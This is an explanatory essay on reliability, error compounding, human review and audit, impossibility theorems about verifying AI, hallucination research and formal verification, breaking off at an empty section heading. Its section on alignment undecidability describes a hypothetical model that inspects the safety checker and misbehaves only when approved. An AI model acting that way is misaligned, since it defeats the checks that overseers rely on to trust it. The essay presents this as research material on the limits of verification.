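# Why perfect reliability is rarely attainable, and why high-stakes fields rely on human review and audit

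## What perfection, reliability, review and audit mean

Reliability is a system's ability to do what its users require, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Perfect reliability would mean no failures at all, and engineers, accountants and safety researchers widely hold that complex systems do not reach it, whether people or machines do the work. In fields where a failure can kill people or ruin them financially, someone other than the maker customarily checks the work. Outside auditors examine the accounts of listed companies, aviation authorities certify aircraft designs before airlines fly them, and engineers check one another's calculations for large structures. The question of outside checking now also arises for artificial intelligence (AI), both for the systems, which write software and take actions on their users' behalf, and for the companies that develop them.

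People often confuse the factual claim that complex systems always make some errors with the recommendation that someone else check them. A person could accept the claim but reject the recommendation, on the ground that checkers err too or that checking costs more than it saves.

### Faults, failures and specifications

A fault is a defect in a design, a program, a part or a record. A failure occurs when a system does not do what it was required to do. A fault can exist long before it causes a failure. For example, a payroll program that mishandles 29 February contains the fault every day but fails once in four years. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) call a fault dormant until it has some effect. They use "error" for the intermediate stage, when part of the system's internal state is wrong but the effect has not yet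 reached anyone outside. In ordinary speech, and in most writing on review and audit, "error" covers the fault, the wrong state and the human slip that caused them.

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, per use or per decision. The unit matters because a rate of one in a thousand means something different for a pump (per hour), a parachute (per jump) and a loan officer (per application).

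A specification is the written statement of what a system must do, and a system is called correct if it meets its specification. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail either because it departs from its specification or because the specification describes the system's purpose badly. Someone who only checks the system against its specification will never find the second kind of failure.

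### Correct, reliable and safe

A system is correct if it has no faults relative to its specification. It is reliable if it rarely fails, which is a matter of degree. It is safe if it does no unacceptable harm. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that reliability and safety are different properties and that neither implies the other. For example, a chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the neighbourhood, and a plant that never operates is perfectly safe but useless for its purpose. Real cases fall between these extremes, and the two aims can conflict. An aircraft carrier that allowed landings only in ideal weather, and only by its most experienced pilots, would have fewer accidents but would train fewer people for combat.

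Correct parts do not guarantee a safe whole either. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software took the signals to mean that the craft had landed, as its requirements told it to, and shut down the engines. The craft crashed. As Leveson and colleagues tell it, the legs, the engines and the software all met their specifications, and the designers had overlooked how they would interact. (The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that some technologies make accidents from unforeseen interactions inevitable.)

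A bare failure rate also counts a misplaced comma and a deleted database as one failure each. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues faced this problem in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), when they scored 15 AI models working as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions. They defined a safety score as one minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the expected severity of the breach. They left this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a high average score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same pattern as common among agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic.

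Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish reliability from average accuracy. Two agents may each succeed at 90% of their attempts, but one always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, while the other fails at random. A supervisor can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but cannot predict which tasks the second will fail.

### Small failure rates over many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps and each step fails with probability *p*. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the steps are statistically independent, meaning that failure at one makes failure at another no more likely, all *n* succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one failure is

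1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the probability of failure per step, *p*, is 0.001. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If any failure ruins the task and nobody corrects it, the task fails about 63% of the time.

| Failure rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
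| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The figure of 63% recurs whenever *p* times *n* equals one, meaning that one failure is expected. The formula suits chains of steps in which one failure spoils the whole result. But a bank that handles a million separate payments a day at 99.9% accuracy will certainly get at least one wrong, so it needs to know the expected number of errors, *p* times *n*, which is about a thousand a day.

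*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a system can take before its chance of having made no errors falls to one half. That number is 69 at 99% reliability per step, 693 at 99.9%, and about 6,900 at 99.99%. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore multiply the length of the tasks a system can finish.

Sinha and colleagues state the two assumptions behind this, a constant and independent success rate and no self-correction, and show that language models do not meet them. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked for a running total as words arrived, a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model answering without intermediate reasoning had less than a 50% chance of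 having made no mistakes. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have been 86%. Accuracy at later turns fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier ones, an effect they did not find in models that reason before answering. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that in four experiments on two reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the opening steps that the long and short versions shared.

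So independence is a first approximation, and its accuracy is still disputed. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per unit of task length, measured by the time a human would need. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The measurements he used, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the ratio between a quarter and a sixth. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord replaced the constant rate with one that falls as a task proceeds. Zhao objects that success-by-length curves cannot settle the matter, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. At great lengths only the easy ones still succeed, so the curve flattens even if the failure rate within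 each task is constant or rising. On other data, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that simple compounding fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and a threshold or sudden cliff fitted best in the rest. The dispute matters for high-stakes use, which requires very high success rates. Ord notes that two formulas that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time.

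Error correction changes the result far more than these refinements do. Suppose a checker looks at every step, repairs the errors it catches and introduces none of its own. If its miss rate, the share of errors it fails to notice, is *m*, the failure rate per step falls from *p* to *p* times *m*. With a miss rate of 10%, the 1,000-step task fails about 9.5% of the time instead of 63%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks it needs just over a million moves. They gave each move to a fresh call to a small language model with an error rate near one in a thousand, and repeated the call until one answer led every other by *k* votes. If a single wrong answer competes with the right one and the votes are independent, the chance that the wrong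 answer wins is

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

With *k* set at 3, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a billion, which cuts the 1,000-step task's chance of failure from 63% to roughly one in a million. Their system completed the million-move puzzle without an error. It needed at least three calls per move, and the *k* required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The puzzle was a favourable case because the researchers supplied the strategy and the work divided into tiny steps with one right answer each. They also had to discard overlong and badly formatted replies because these tended to be wrong together, and voting relies on errors being independent.

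Another method besides voting is to let an agent return to an earlier state and try again. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this by saving checkpoints of the agent's working context and environment, which raised success rates on long engineering tasks.

### Three readings of "imperfection is fundamental"

The claim that imperfection is fundamental to complex systems can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

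It can mean that mathematics or logic makes error unavoidable in every system of a certain kind. A single faultless system of that kind would disprove this claim.

The claim that perfect reliability is rarely attainable can mean that nobody can demonstrate the absence of error. On this reading, faultless systems may exist, perhaps in large numbers, but their owners cannot tell them from systems whose faults have not yet caused a failure. Refuting the claim would require a method for demonstrating the absence of error, since a system that has never failed may still have faults.

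"Rarely attainable" can also mean that removing the last errors costs more than it is worth. Whether it does depends on the price of removing them and the harm they could cause. Removing more errors becomes worthwhile when tools for finding faults get cheaper, or when an office program is used to run a hospital ward.

Writers shift between these readings. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook wrote that the complexity of these systems makes it "impossible for them to run without multiple ...", which sounds like logical necessity. Two sentences later, he gives economic cost as the main obstacle to removing the flaws and adds that it is hard to see beforehand how a given flaw might contribute to an accident. This is mainly the claim about cost, with a little of the claim about demonstration, and it is much weaker than "impossible".

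### Kinds of checking

The words for checking overlap, and professions use them differently. They come apart most clearly by who checks, when, and against what.

| | Who checks | When | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Someone other than the maker, often a colleague | Usually before the work takes effect | The specification, professional standards and the reviewer's own judgement |
| Inspection | A trained examiner, from inside or outside the organisation | At set points in manufacture or use | Stated requirements for the particular item |
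| Audit | A party independent of those under examination | Usually after the event, or at intervals | Criteria fixed in advance, such as a law, a standard or a contract |
| Certification | An authority or recognised body | Before use or sale, often with renewals | A published standard |
| Monitoring | The operator, a regulator or an automatic device | Continuously, during use | Expected behaviour and agreed limits |

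One reason to review early is to save money. *Software reviews*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes reviews as a main way to find errors before they spread to later stages of development, where they are much more expensive to correct. In software, "inspection" usually means the strict procedure that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s, while in other trades it means examining a physical object, such as a weld or a wing.

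Audit has the most exact definition. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes it as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. First-party audits are internal, second-party audits are carried out by a customer or other interested party, and third-party audits are carried out by an independent body or public authority. Auditors have limited time and money, so they generally work from samples, and their conclusions can be no more certain than the samples allow. Financial auditors therefore seek reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement.

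Certification ends in a formal finding that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), examiners determine the facts, someone reviews them, someone decides whether the standard is met, and a body issues a statement. Surveillance may follow to check whether the statement still holds. Certification bodies may need certifying too, which is called accreditation.

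"Independent" has two meanings here. An auditor is independent if they have no financial or personal reason to please the party under audit. Checkers are statistically independent if one checker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Two auditors with no stake in the result may still tend to make the same mistakes because they learned from the same textbook.

### The argument for checking

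With these terms in place, the usual case for review and audit runs as follows.

1. Complex systems, human or artificial, make errors.
2. The makers of these systems miss some of the errors.
3. Another party can catch some of the errors that the makers miss.
4. In high-stakes work, the harm that such checking avoids exceeds its cost.
5. Therefore someone other than the maker should check high-stakes work.

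The opening premise is weaker than the slogan about imperfection. It requires only that errors be frequent or serious enough to matter, and a record of past failures would support it just as well as a theorem would. Someone who believes only that a system can't be proven faultless can reach the same conclusion by a slightly different argument, since an owner who can't tell whether a system has faults has a reason to look for them.

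Premise 3 concerns the errors that remain after the makers have finished, which may differ from errors in general. A checker with the same training and blind spots as the makers could catch many mistakes in a random sample but almost none of these. Premise 4 compares the errors caught, weighted by the harm each would have done, with the checker's time, the delay, and the false alarms, which are correct items that the checker marks as errors.

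The other party in the five lines need not be a person. A second program could fill the role, as the repeated calls did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. An argument for human review in particular also needs the premise that people catch errors an automatic check of similar cost would miss, or that somebody has to be answerable for the decision.

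## What impossibility theorems prove about error

The case for checking starts from the premise that complex systems make errors. Several theorems appear to guarantee this, and if they did, nobody would need a record of past failures to support it. Some date from the 1930s and concern computer programs in general, while others are recent and concern language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Some of these theorems limit what anyone can verify about a system, and others limit how accurate the system can be.

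### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this. Suppose a program *H* could. Someone could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own text and does the opposite of what *H* predicts. *D* loops for ever if *H* outputs "stops" and stops if *H* outputs "runs for ever", so *H* is wrong about *D* either way.

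Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how it is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never outputs a password" is one such property, whereas "has fewer than 100 lines" concerns only the text, and anyone can check it by counting.

The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever outputs a password. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P*, discards its output, and then outputs a password. The new program outputs a password exactly when *P* halts, so we could use the checker to find out whether *P* halts. Turing proved that no program can do this for every *P*, so the checker can't exist.

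### Whether anyone can verify alignment

An AI system is aligned if it does what people intend. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume that we already have a "judge", a program that labels any output acceptable or unacceptable. They use Rice's theorem to show that no checker can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether the judge would accept its output on every input. They give the example of a model that runs the checker on its own code and misbehaves only if the checker approves it.

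Later papers draw broader conclusions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no system can be both fully general and certifiably safe over time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites undecidability as one of several grounds for the claim in its title. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes furthest and calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible".

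These conclusions go further than the theorem supports. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right verdict on every program, but it doesn't rule out a correct verdict on any particular program, and people do prove things about particular programs. A cautious builder can use only programs that come with a proof of safety and reject the rest, including some that are safe. In the terms used for human checkers, this policy has a miss rate of zero but produces false alarms.

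Melo and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from their own theorem. Engineers could build an unlimited family of provably aligned systems by starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. In the simplest design, a judge inspects everything the model produces, and a filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one. This works for any model that is certain to halt, but it requires extra computation and makes the model somewhat less useful. It also needs a judge whose decisions reflect what people want, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty. Agents run a model in a loop, which can remove the guarantee of halting unless something forces the loop to end.

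Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could settle any question about one of them by trying every case. A model that always halts and takes inputs of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible inputs. At 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of plain text, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Trying them all is infeasible, even though the question is decidable.

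Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection to the appeal to finite machines. He concedes that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that a useful certificate must cover every finite configuration the system might reach. He cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. The earlier reply applies again, because even without a complete list, people can still prove individual statements on it, such as those that follow from logic alone.

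Gumbau Mezquita's result about systems that rewrite their own code has a similar gap. The theorem assumes a rewriting rule that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. A rule that installs a new version only with a proof of its safety would not meet that assumption. He reasonably counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but his theorem doesn't measure how much usefulness systems lose under them.

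Other results concern how much computation checking requires. Großmann notes that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long on the hardest cases. Yao places verifying a policy's safety in a comparable class, explicitly assuming that "safe" means harmless on every possible input. Both results describe the worst case. Großmann accepts that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and says that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. He defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases.

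That defence is strongest for large AI models as companies now build them. Training produces a network with no accompanying proof, and whoever receives it can't count on a general procedure for certifying it. These theorems don't settle whether someone could verify that particular network in practice.

### The diagonal argument about language models

In ordinary usage, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define the term more formally in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They assume a "ground truth" that assigns exactly one correct answer to every possible question. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong however long it trains.

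The proof sets up a table with a row for each stage of each model's training and a column for each possible question. It then uses the diagonal to define the ground truth. In this small version, the correct answer to each question is the diagonal entry plus one.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 4 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 7 | **5** | 1 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 5 | **9** |
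| Ground truth | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose the models are numbered in a list, and the correct answer to question *n* differs from model *n*'s answer. Then every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to question *n* instead differs from the answers of all the first *n* models, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. Model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every question after it. The list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than some power of the question's length, which covers all current designs.

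The proof takes any such list of models and uses their answers to construct a ground truth on which every one of them errs. It therefore implies nothing about chemistry, tax law or any other subject whose facts do not depend on what language models output. The constructed truth is computable, so a program outside the list can answer all these questions correctly. Each question has only one correct answer, so "I don't know" generally counts as a hallucination.

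*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and calls hallucination "an inevitable feature of any learning system operating over open-ended domains". It assumes a computable list of all computable language models, but no such list exists if "language model" means any program that answers every question. If one did, the diagonal truth, which is built to disagree with every program on the list, would itself be on the list and would have to disagree with itself.

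### Infinitely many errors can be improbable

In the best-known reply to Xu and colleagues, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. They prove a stronger version, in which a single ground truth makes every computable model err infinitely often, but point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that answers only the first thirty questions correctly fails on infinitely many others, but users see an error less than once in a billion questions.

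Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable learner can make the probability of error as low as desired, whatever the ground truth. The proof uses a deliberately crude learner that memorises its training questions and answers and returns a blank for anything else. The proof assumes that every training answer is acceptable, that training questions arise in the same way as users' questions, and that there is enough data.

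The last assumption is very demanding, because the data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With a 27-character alphabet, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no learner does much better without stronger assumptions about language. They use the memoriser, which isn't meant as a practical design, to argue that real models hallucinate because of their data or algorithms, and that the diagonal argument doesn't explain these errors.

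They also concede that whether a very small probability is acceptable depends on the field. Großmann objects to near-perfect alignment, arguing that rare failures still add up at scale and that systems that copy themselves or influence one another can spread a single failure.

### Avoiding error by declining to answer

A system that may say "I don't know" can avoid all errors by saying it every time, so it matters how many correct answers it gives up to reduce error. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measures this tradeoff using coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and the hallucination rate, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If it abstains on the 30 it is least sure of, and 15 of its errors were among them, it gives 5 wrong answers out of 70. The hallucination rate falls from 20% to about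 7%, but the model also withholds 15 correct answers.

In some subjects the loss of coverage is unavoidable. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers formal theories of arithmetic, which prove some statements, disprove others and leave the rest undecided. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. If one could, the statements it answered "yes" to would form a computable set containing everything provable and nothing disprovable, and logicians proved decades ago that no such set exists.

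A program that may run for ever can meet the same demand by searching through all possible proofs until it finds one for or against the statement. But no program can recognise in general when neither proof exists and it should abstain. In some theories, however, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, an algorithm can settle every question. Imamura notes that his theorem gives no estimate of how often deployed systems hallucinate.

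Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a related result about systems that may abstain. It depends on three strict definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
- It is trusted if a given group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

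They prove that no system can meet all three. In the simplest version of the proof, *A* is a system that always finishes, and *G* is a program that runs *A* to check whether *G* itself halts. If *A* outputs "halts", *G* loops forever. Otherwise, *G* halts. An accurate *A* can't output "halts", because that would make the output false, so *G* halts. Anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can therefore conclude that *G* halts, but *A* can never output that answer.

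A version with a time limit also applies to finite tasks. For any limit *T*, some program has a short proof that it won't halt within *T* steps, yet an accurate and trusted *A* needs nearly *T* steps to answer. Another version replaces perfect accuracy with stated probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones.

The human advantage here depends on the assumption that *A* is accurate. If that assumption is wrong, the human's conclusion may be wrong too. The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, because a system fails it by leaving unsolved a single problem built specifically to defeat it. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general. They note that an extended system *A*′ could solve the problem that defeated *A*, though someone could then build a new problem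 to defeat *A*′. So the theorem gives some support to having an outside party check a system, but that party could be another program.

### The link between hallucination and missing data

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation for mistakes about ordinary facts that the theorems above don't explain, such as a chatbot inventing a stranger's birthday. It concerns base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, when a model learns to match the patterns in a large body of text. The paper shows that a base model that fits this text well will produce some false statements even if every statement in the text is true.

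The argument compares generating statements with the apparently easier task of sorting true ones from false ones. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible but wrong ones. The sorting test draws half its items from the training distribution and half at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test if the examiner marks a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of wrong statements. Let *mis* be the share of test items that this procedure sorts wrongly, and *err* the probability that the model generates a wrong statement. Then

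*err* ≥ 2 × *mis* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the frequency with which such statements occur in the training distribution.

The inequality follows in three steps. Half the test items are wrong statements and half are true text, so 2 × *mis* is the fraction of wrong statements above the threshold plus the fraction of true text at or below it.

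1. Every wrong statement above the threshold has a probability greater than 1/|*E*|. The fraction of wrong statements above the threshold is therefore no larger than the model's chance of generating one of them.
2. Apart from the gap *δ*, the fraction of true text at or below the threshold equals the model's chance of generating something at or below it. That output is either wrong or valid, and all the valid statements down there have a combined probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|.
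3. Adding the two gives at most the model's total chance of generating a wrong statement, plus |*V*|/|*E*|, plus *δ*. Rearranging gives the bound.

The bound is informative when wrong statements greatly outnumber valid ones and *δ* is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps *δ* small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its training score, so training tends to remove the gap.

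Birthdays illustrate the bound because no one can infer one person's birthday from other people's. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Turing, the share of a sample seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next draw will be something not yet seen. So about 20% of the time, the model has no data on the birthday in question, and a guess among 365 dates will almost always be wrong. A base model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

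The exact theorem subtracts several corrections from the 20%. One is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points, because each person has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. Another is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, this correction is about 0.5 points, and the lower bound for a perfectly calibrated model is about 19%. With a million examples, the correction is nearly 12 points and the lower bound drops to about 8%. The theorem holds with at least 99% probability over the random facts and training data.

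Not all hallucinations come from missing data. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The related model R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and found the single D. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to R1 being a better model, since the two probably had similar training data.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" limits its claim under a heading stating that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A question-answering database with a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to anything outside its scope. The paper's inequality implies that a language model that makes no such errors must be poorly calibrated in the paper's sense. Nothing prevents later training from producing such a model, and later training often makes models less calibrated.

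Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after that later training largely because of how developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Developers can change a scoring rule, unlike a limit of logic, and they propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

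### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

Some newer tests do penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results in November, and even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

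By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 44. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and answered 67% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale suggests, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly and left about 9% unanswered, so it still guessed far more often than it abstained.

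Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on a revised version of the test, with 79% correct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates on that version, at 4%. The benchmark calculates this rate by taking the questions a model did not answer correctly and finding the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. A model that answers few questions correctly can therefore still have a low rate if it usually abstains on the rest. In the earlier results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

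Reported rates also depend on how developers measure them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but a copy archived about three hours later listed 2%. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same revision, although neither model had changed. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates.

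### What the theorems establish about systems in use

| Result | When it applies | What follows for a system in use |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | One method must give a correct verdict on every program | A regulator can't have a universal safety checker, but can require designs that come with proofs |
| Diagonal argument | The ground truth may depend on the models' own answers | Nothing about how often a product errs on its users' questions |
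| Computable inseparability | The subject is undecidable and the system must always finish | A mathematical assistant that never errs must sometimes decline questions that have a provable answer |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | People assume the system never errs, and may build problems from its own code | Some questions about the system are easier for an outsider to settle |
| Kalai and colleagues | A well-calibrated base model must produce facts that follow no pattern | Expect invented details about obscure people and events, unless later training teaches the model to abstain or it can look the facts up |

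Only the last of these gives a number that an engineer could compare with a product's record, and it covers a narrow class of facts. Many everyday errors fall outside all five. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests how often models get easy questions right every time, and Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best score is 92.4%. No theorem requires a system to fail at easy arithmetic, and a pocket calculator doesn't fail at it. The premise that current AI systems make errors rests on measurements like those from this exam.

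## How far machine-checked proof removes error

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. This is the strongest objection to the claim that imperfection is fundamental. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tried, a proof can cover every possible input. If the proof is sound, the program has no faults relative to its specification. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such proofs for particular programs. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 verified systems in use, including operating systems and software for aircraft and a nuclear plant.

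### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used examples. The user supplies a program, a specification and a proof, and a small core called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows fixed rules. The kernel should reject any invalid step, no matter who wrote the proof.

The kernel can't check whether the specification describes what anyone wanted. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would be useless, but the proof that it meets the specification would be valid, since an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The table shows what must be added to the specification to exclude such programs.

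| What the specification requires | A program that still passes | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Returns an empty list | (nothing) |
| Also, the same length as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also, the same values as the input | Repeats the wrong value | 1, 1, 3 |
| Also, each value as often as in the input | Only a program that sorts | 1, 3, 3 |

Even the full version allows a program that takes a century to finish.

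### What people still have to trust

Engineers call everything that a proof takes for granted its trusted computing base. It usually includes:

- the specification, along with any assumptions written into the theorem
- the proof checker
- the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, and the runtime, which handles memory and files while the program runs
- the hardware
- any code that has no proof, often the parts that read files or network messages.

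Further proofs can shorten this list of things people have to trust. *Granite* (2026) describes a processor design with a machine-checked proof that still relies on, among other things, a roughly 700-line description of what the processor's instructions should do. When engineers join that proof to one about the software that runs on the processor, people no longer have to trust the description. They still have to trust the kernel and the models of memory and the outside world, and a correctly designed chip can still wear out.

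### Faults in the code around the proof

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, compared verified and ordinary code directly. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, then compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

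One of these was CompCert, a compiler whose central stages have a machine-checked proof. The researchers found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which had no proof at the time. They also found that its specification of PowerPC processors omitted a limit on the size of one number, although a tool that ran after the compiler caught the bad values. They found none of the middle-stage bugs that they had found in every other compiler. After the developers extended the proof to more of the front end, the researchers found no wrong-code bugs in about six years of processor time.

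Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in three research prototypes. Distributed systems run on several computers that must keep their data consistent, even when messages arrive late or twice. The researchers found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk
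- 3 in the verification tools, two of which could let incorrect programs pass
- 2 in the specifications.

In one system, the shim layer treated each network read as a client's whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces crashed the server. The researchers searched for bugs for more than eight months and found none in the verified protocols, whereas mature unverified systems had many protocol bugs.

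AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs for lean-zip, a file-compression program. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. A program that never compressed anything would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has proofs about the compression format too. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes having a Claude agent test lean-zip in April 2026. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent ran the program 105,823,818 times on generated inputs over about 19 hours.

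The agent found two bugs. One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which had no proof. It tried to reserve as much memory as the size stated in the file, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of exabytes crashed it. The other was in Lean's runtime. When a program asked for nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes of overhead, the total wrapped around past zero, and the runtime reserved about 23 bytes for data that could be far longer. Every Lean program relied on that code. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code.

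### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

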